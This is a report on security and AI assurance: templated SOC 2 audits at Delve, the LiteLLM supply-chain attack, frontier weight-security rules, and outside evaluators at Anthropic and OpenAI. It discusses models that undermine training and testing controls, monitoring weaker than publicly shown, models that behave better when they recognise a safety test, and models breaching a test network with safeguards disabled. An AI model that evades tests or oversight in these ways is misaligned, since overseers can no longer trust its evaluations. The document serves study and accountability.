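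The test results are harder to explain than the identical descriptions, which might only show that customers were lazy. All 259 Type 2 reports recorded that the auditor could not test the data-deletion control because no customer had left during the period. Many of the companies were start-ups with few customers, so this could be true of many of them. But even if each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. With a 90% chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion.

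Another control required the company to hold insurance against cyberattacks. All 259 reports recorded that this control could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. That reason makes no sense, since an auditor can test the control by asking to see the insurance policy. Probably nobody tried to test it.

deepdelver concludes that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms signed them without checking. In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company denies this. It says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft to edit, after which licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can use their own auditor or choose an accredited one from Delve's network. According to Delve, the reports resemble each other because most compliance platforms use a fixed set of controls,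 and the auditors supply the templates. It also says that the ready-made board minutes on its platform, which deepdelver calls fake evidence, are templates for customers to correct.

Standard controls would explain why 259 companies promised the same things, but not why 259 tests had the same results. Delve's better defence is that these were drafts, which would prove little if auditors later tested the controls and rewrote the results. deepdelver compared some drafts with the final versions that customers had published and found no difference except a digital signature. That is serious evidence about those reports, but the comparison did not cover all 259.

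Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, replied a second time in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped all automation that touched the auditors' work, and offered free repeat audits and penetration tests. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen the spreadsheet and mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. If so, the theft may well have been a crime, but Kaushik also acknowledged that the spreadsheet was Delve's own.

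Several Delve customers announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. One customer, Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the open question is whether anyone verified them properly. A company can be secure even if its report is worthless, but such a report gives its customers no reason to believe that it is.

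### Who chooses the auditor

AICPA rules require accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations to be independent of the client in fact and in appearance. The client pays the auditor, which is a long-standing conflict of interest. Compliance platforms add a newer one, because a platform may send an audit firm hundreds of clients, and a firm that records too many exceptions could lose its main source of work.

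KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* (2026) identifies undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats in such arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that clients may question an auditor's independence if the auditor accepts unrealistic deadlines or the platform promises clients a favourable result.

A very low price is another warning sign. deepdelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. KPMG makes a similar complaint about cut-price newcomers in *Beyond compliance*, though it competes with them.

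Accounting firms in the United States review each other's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA told these reviewers how to look for mass-produced SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reading one report is often not enough, because a copied report can look normal until it is compared with another. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, the reviewer may select about five engagements and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Engagements in which all of these are identical, with no adjustment for each client's risks, do not meet professional standards.

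The consequences are fairly mild. The firm may have to change its quality procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished work, although state boards of accountancy can also act against its licence. A customer with two suppliers that used the same auditor can likewise compare their reports, and should worry if the test results match word for word.

ISO certificates are overseen differently, with accreditation bodies checking the certification bodies. A customer can look for a certificate in the public database IAF CertSearch. But accreditation is voluntary, and an unaccredited body can issue a certificate that looks much the same.

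### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models, so it often runs on machines that hold passwords for several AI providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, on 24 March 2026. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a server that did not belong to LiteLLM.

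The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it ran automatically on its code. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier. TechInformed reports that, according to LiteLLM, the damage was worse because it shared one build environment between tasks, kept its long-lived release passwords there, and always fetched the latest Trivy instead of a fixed version. The attackers then bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded their files directly. A user caught the attack partly by luck, after a bug in the second version crashed their computer and they investigated.

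The number of victims is uncertain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. A week after the attack, LiteLLM had about 3.5 million downloads a day, or about 97,000 every 40 minutes, so the 434,000 figure may include pipelines that never installed a malicious version.

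At the time, LiteLLM's website described the company as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled the certification work. *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia's announcement of the company's plans, does not mention Delve. It says that LiteLLM will repeat both certifications with Vanta, a competing platform, and find independent auditors. According to Digital Today, LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would choose the auditor itself.

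### Why the breach does not settle whether the report was sound

If LiteLLM had required a second engineer to approve every release, and an auditor had sampled 25 releases and found all 25 approved, the report would have been accurate. The attack would still have worked, because the malicious versions never went through the process the auditor sampled. Trivy's scan results could even have counted in LiteLLM's favour, since companies show auditors such results as evidence that they look for vulnerabilities.

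The usefulness of a SOC 2 report also depends on its scope. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package that fixes the version of each component. A SOC 2 report on the hosted service alone could have been correct but useless to someone who installed the free version from PyPI.

A breach is some evidence that the supplier's report was unreliable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suppliers have unreliable reports, and that in a year attackers breach 3% of those suppliers and 1% of the others (these figures are invented). Attackers would then breach three suppliers with unreliable reports and nine with sound ones, so a customer who hears of a breach should raise the probability that the supplier's report was unreliable from 10% to 25%.

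Before the LiteLLM breach, a technical reviewer who read the build configuration could have flagged the stored passwords and the lack of a fixed version for the Trivy scanner. A SOC 2 auditor might have flagged them too, because the criteria cover system access and vendor management. But the auditor tests the controls that the company lists, and that list can satisfy the criteria without specifying how one scanner's version is managed.

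In response to the attack, LiteLLM gave customers ways to check its software themselves. The company compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and published a hash for each one. It now also signs its Docker images. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) adds that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions. Running LiteLLM inside a TEE would not have been enough to stop the attack, because the chip signs a measurement of whatever software is loaded, even if it is malicious.

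### New criteria for AI

Auditors can already fit AI into the general SOC 2 criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* explains how a company might do this by adding AI risks to its ordinary risk assessment. The result depends on whether the company is willing to list controls for its models. Standards bodies and governments have begun to write more specific rules, but most are still drafts or pilots.

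- **SOC 2 criteria.** The AICPA proposed a revision in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*. KPMG expects the new version to cover AI. A second proposal, which O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported in November, would change how suppliers describe their systems.
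- **A certification for AI agents.** The AICPA is developing one with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy gives early 2027 as the expected launch.
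- **Rules for ISO 42001 auditors.** ISO 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO 42001 certificates, including the competence of their auditors.
- **US government guidance and contracts.** NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, as Betancourt, in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, describes. It applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework to AI. A proposed 2026 contract clause would go further and bind companies that supply AI to federal agencies (McGuireWoods' *Subject to Inquiry* calls the new requirements "material").

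ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and the current SOC 2 criteria do not require evidence from hardware attestation, and it is unclear whether the new rules will. A supplier can volunteer this evidence by listing a control, for example that its app refuses any server whose measurement is missing from the public log. Sampling old connections would be a weak test of that control. A better test would be to start a server with an unlisted image and check whether the app refuses to connect. WhatsApp's app would have failed a version of this test before its repairs, because it accepted servers that sent no transparency proof.

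Accountants could add more by examining facts that a chip's signed attestation cannot cover, such as who entered the server room, who enrolled each processor and who approved each release. The closest existing example is Ernst & Young's examination of how Apple issues certificates to its servers.

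## Frontier developers: what regulators and outside assessors receive

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to copy. A SOC 2 report provides little evidence about whether such a service would succeed. The EU and California now expect these developers to explain how they protect their weights, but neither requires them to publish an audit like the two of WhatsApp. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices, mainly to study how the models behave rather than how well they are protected from theft.

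### Why stolen weights are a separate threat

A developer controls a model only while it runs on machines the developer manages. There, the developer can filter harmful requests, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without these controls and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't patch the copy or take it back. RAND, an American research institute, writes that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights.

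The size of a model's weights gives the developer some protection. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit per second would extend that to 185 days. A busy service needs more capacity than that to send its answers, but text is tiny compared with the weights, so even a looser limit gives the security team time to notice a theft.

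Attackers may also want the methods used to train the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. Neither encryption nor a trusted execution environment (TEE) would prevent that kind of leak.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop. The last three columns give the approximate size of the operation RAND assumed for each level.

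| Level | Strongest attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agency, in a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

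*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises the report, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote when the company was called Pattern Labs. The report covers 38 types of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. A developer that blocks 37 of them but leaves the last open to a criminal group has not reached SL3. One serious audit finding can therefore disprove a claimed level, but a clean audit can't fully establish that the developer has reached it.

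SL5, the highest security level, is still partly a research goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations, and is only the first revision of a standard for reaching it.

AI may also change what each kind of attacker can do. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur attacker would cover nearly six runs. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. Ordinary customers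 can't do this, but a thief with the weights could, so one successful theft might make the next one easier.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

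A company that signs the Code must set a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also take account of what the company's models can do now and may soon be able to do. The Code sets no minimum RAND level, so two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different goals and each claim to have met its own.

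The company then has to put suitable measures in place. For weights it hasn't released, the Code's list includes a register of every device that stores them, alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, strong encryption and restricted access to data centres. It also includes confidential computing with attested TEEs, "as appropriate". Measures against insider threats include background checks. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

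The Code lists outside security reviews as one way to check these measures, but gives companies some room to use alternatives. It is stricter about tests of the model's behaviour, which qualified outside evaluators must carry out unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators.

The AI Office receives two main documents: a framework that explains how the company manages severe risks in general, and a report on each model. The model report states the security goal, the security measures and how they meet the goal. It also includes any available reports from outside security reviewers, subject to confidentiality agreements. The company may not redact either document for commercial reasons. It must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it.

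The public gets much less. The company publishes summaries of the two documents only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken its security. The AI Office can demand more information and appoint independent experts to examine a model. Unless it does, it learns about a company's security mostly from the company itself.

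### California's law and high-risk systems in the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements.

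SB 53 doesn't require an outside security audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to let them test its defences. If it removes information from a published document to protect trade secrets or security, it has to explain why and keep the full version for five years.

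The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the definition includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model without causing such harm, that part of the definition would not apply, whereas a company following the EU Code would have five days to report the theft.

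The AI Act has a separate security duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These systems must resist attempts to change their behaviour, including through poisoned training data, altered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems and many regulated products.

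| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Meet a goal the company sets | Publish a description and follow it | Make the system resist attacks |
| Outside security check | Listed, with room for alternatives | Not required | Required for some systems |
| What the government receives | Framework, model reports and breach reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documents on request |
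| What the public receives | Summaries where needed | Framework and a report on each new model | For most listed uses, an entry in an EU database |

Developers disclose more to the public under SB 53 and more to the regulator under the EU Code. Neither ensures that an independent team has tried to steal the model weights. A published description is useful because prosecutors can hold the company to it, but they may not learn that it is false until there is a breach or a whistleblower comes forward.

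### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but on more limited terms.

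OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

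The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A dangerous model may exist inside the company for some time before its release, so the public could miss the most urgent findings. The full version of the results goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but Transluce's published terms don't mention sending it to a regulator.

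Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will study whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them during training, testing and internal use. The staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet the pledge. Transluce itself also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled.

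Security is a legitimate reason for some of these limits. An assessor with an employee's access is a potential insider threat, and a criminal or spy could target the assessor's laptop instead of the developer's. OpenAI vets Transluce's staff and gives them devices to use on site. These precautions reduce the risk of theft, but they also give the company some control over who assesses it and what those assessors can see.

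### How withheld evidence changed METR's conclusions

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and gives reviewers a fuller one. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

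Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating on METR's behalf. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR's employee-like access began. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

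The reason for a rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, the next model may be safe under the same monitoring, but if it is low because the current model lacks certain skills, the argument fails once a model acquires them. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with METR about July's models and still been too confident about later ones.

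METR found a similar problem in another part of the report. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

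METR reached that view during a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, the team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed.

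With a range that wide, readers need the evidence to judge the estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see where they are relying on METR's judgment.

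Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this reliance is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with an agreed standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If only a few assessors see the evidence, others can't challenge their methods or develop better ones. Anthropic has responded to this kind of concern by saying that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold an example of a monitor that failed, if the developer can describe the failure without exposing a flaw that still exists.

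### Testing a model without revealing its weights

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running some tests inside a TEE. A regulator could then check that a published score came from a given model and test, while the developer keeps its weights private and the auditor keeps its questions private. Keeping the questions private also stops the developer from training the model on them.

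1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a key pair. Its attestation covers the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single overall result.
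5. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public transparency log.
6. When someone later uses the model, another TEE loads the weights, confirms that their hash matches the one in the log and attaches a new attestation to each answer.

Step 6 is important because a developer could otherwise test a cautious model and sell a different one. It also requires the developer to run its commercial service in TEEs, which is a much bigger commitment than taking one test.

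The result itself could reveal a very small amount of information about the weights. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so one test can leak at most about nine bits. The test model has eight billion weights of four bits each, or 32 billion bits in total, so an auditor would need billions of tests to extract it this way.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that at the time couldn't use a GPU. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to four bits per weight to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same model on an ordinary CPU, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

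| | TEE | CPU without a TEE | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The full protocol costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU ($5.80 against $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary CPU without the trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. A million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

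That is slow but not expensive, and the researchers expected a newer GPU with confidential computing to bring the overhead down to about five times. This estimate may be too high, because Asad and Grunseid later measured a slowdown of only about 3% when running a model on eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs.

Quantization is a more serious limitation. The protocol can prove that a smaller model came from a particular larger one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the smaller model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, partly because some of its answers were in a format the program couldn't read. The rate of toxic answers differed by only about 0.2 percentage points. A regulator that wanted to rely on a smaller model's score would have to know which results carry over.

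The scheme also depends on the hardware being secure. An attacker who stole an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, could sign a score for a test that never took place. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that a regulator could rely on whichever it trusts. But this would put the weights and test questions in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

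Another weak point in the prototype is llama.cpp, the software it uses to run models. Its file parser has had repeated memory flaws, and the model file comes from the company that wants a good score. The sandbox should prevent a malicious file from taking over the rest of the TEE, but the protocol's description suggests that the test program and the model share that sandbox. If they do, an exploit might be able to change the score without escaping, and the hardware would then sign the false score as the result of a genuine test.

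A valid certificate can still be misleading if the test was poor. For example, a model might recognise a safety test and behave better during it. To investigate that, an assessor might need to read the model's reasoning, compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary use, and ask the developer for more records. METR and Apollo Research are trying to do this work inside the companies, and a fixed program that returns a single score can't replace it.
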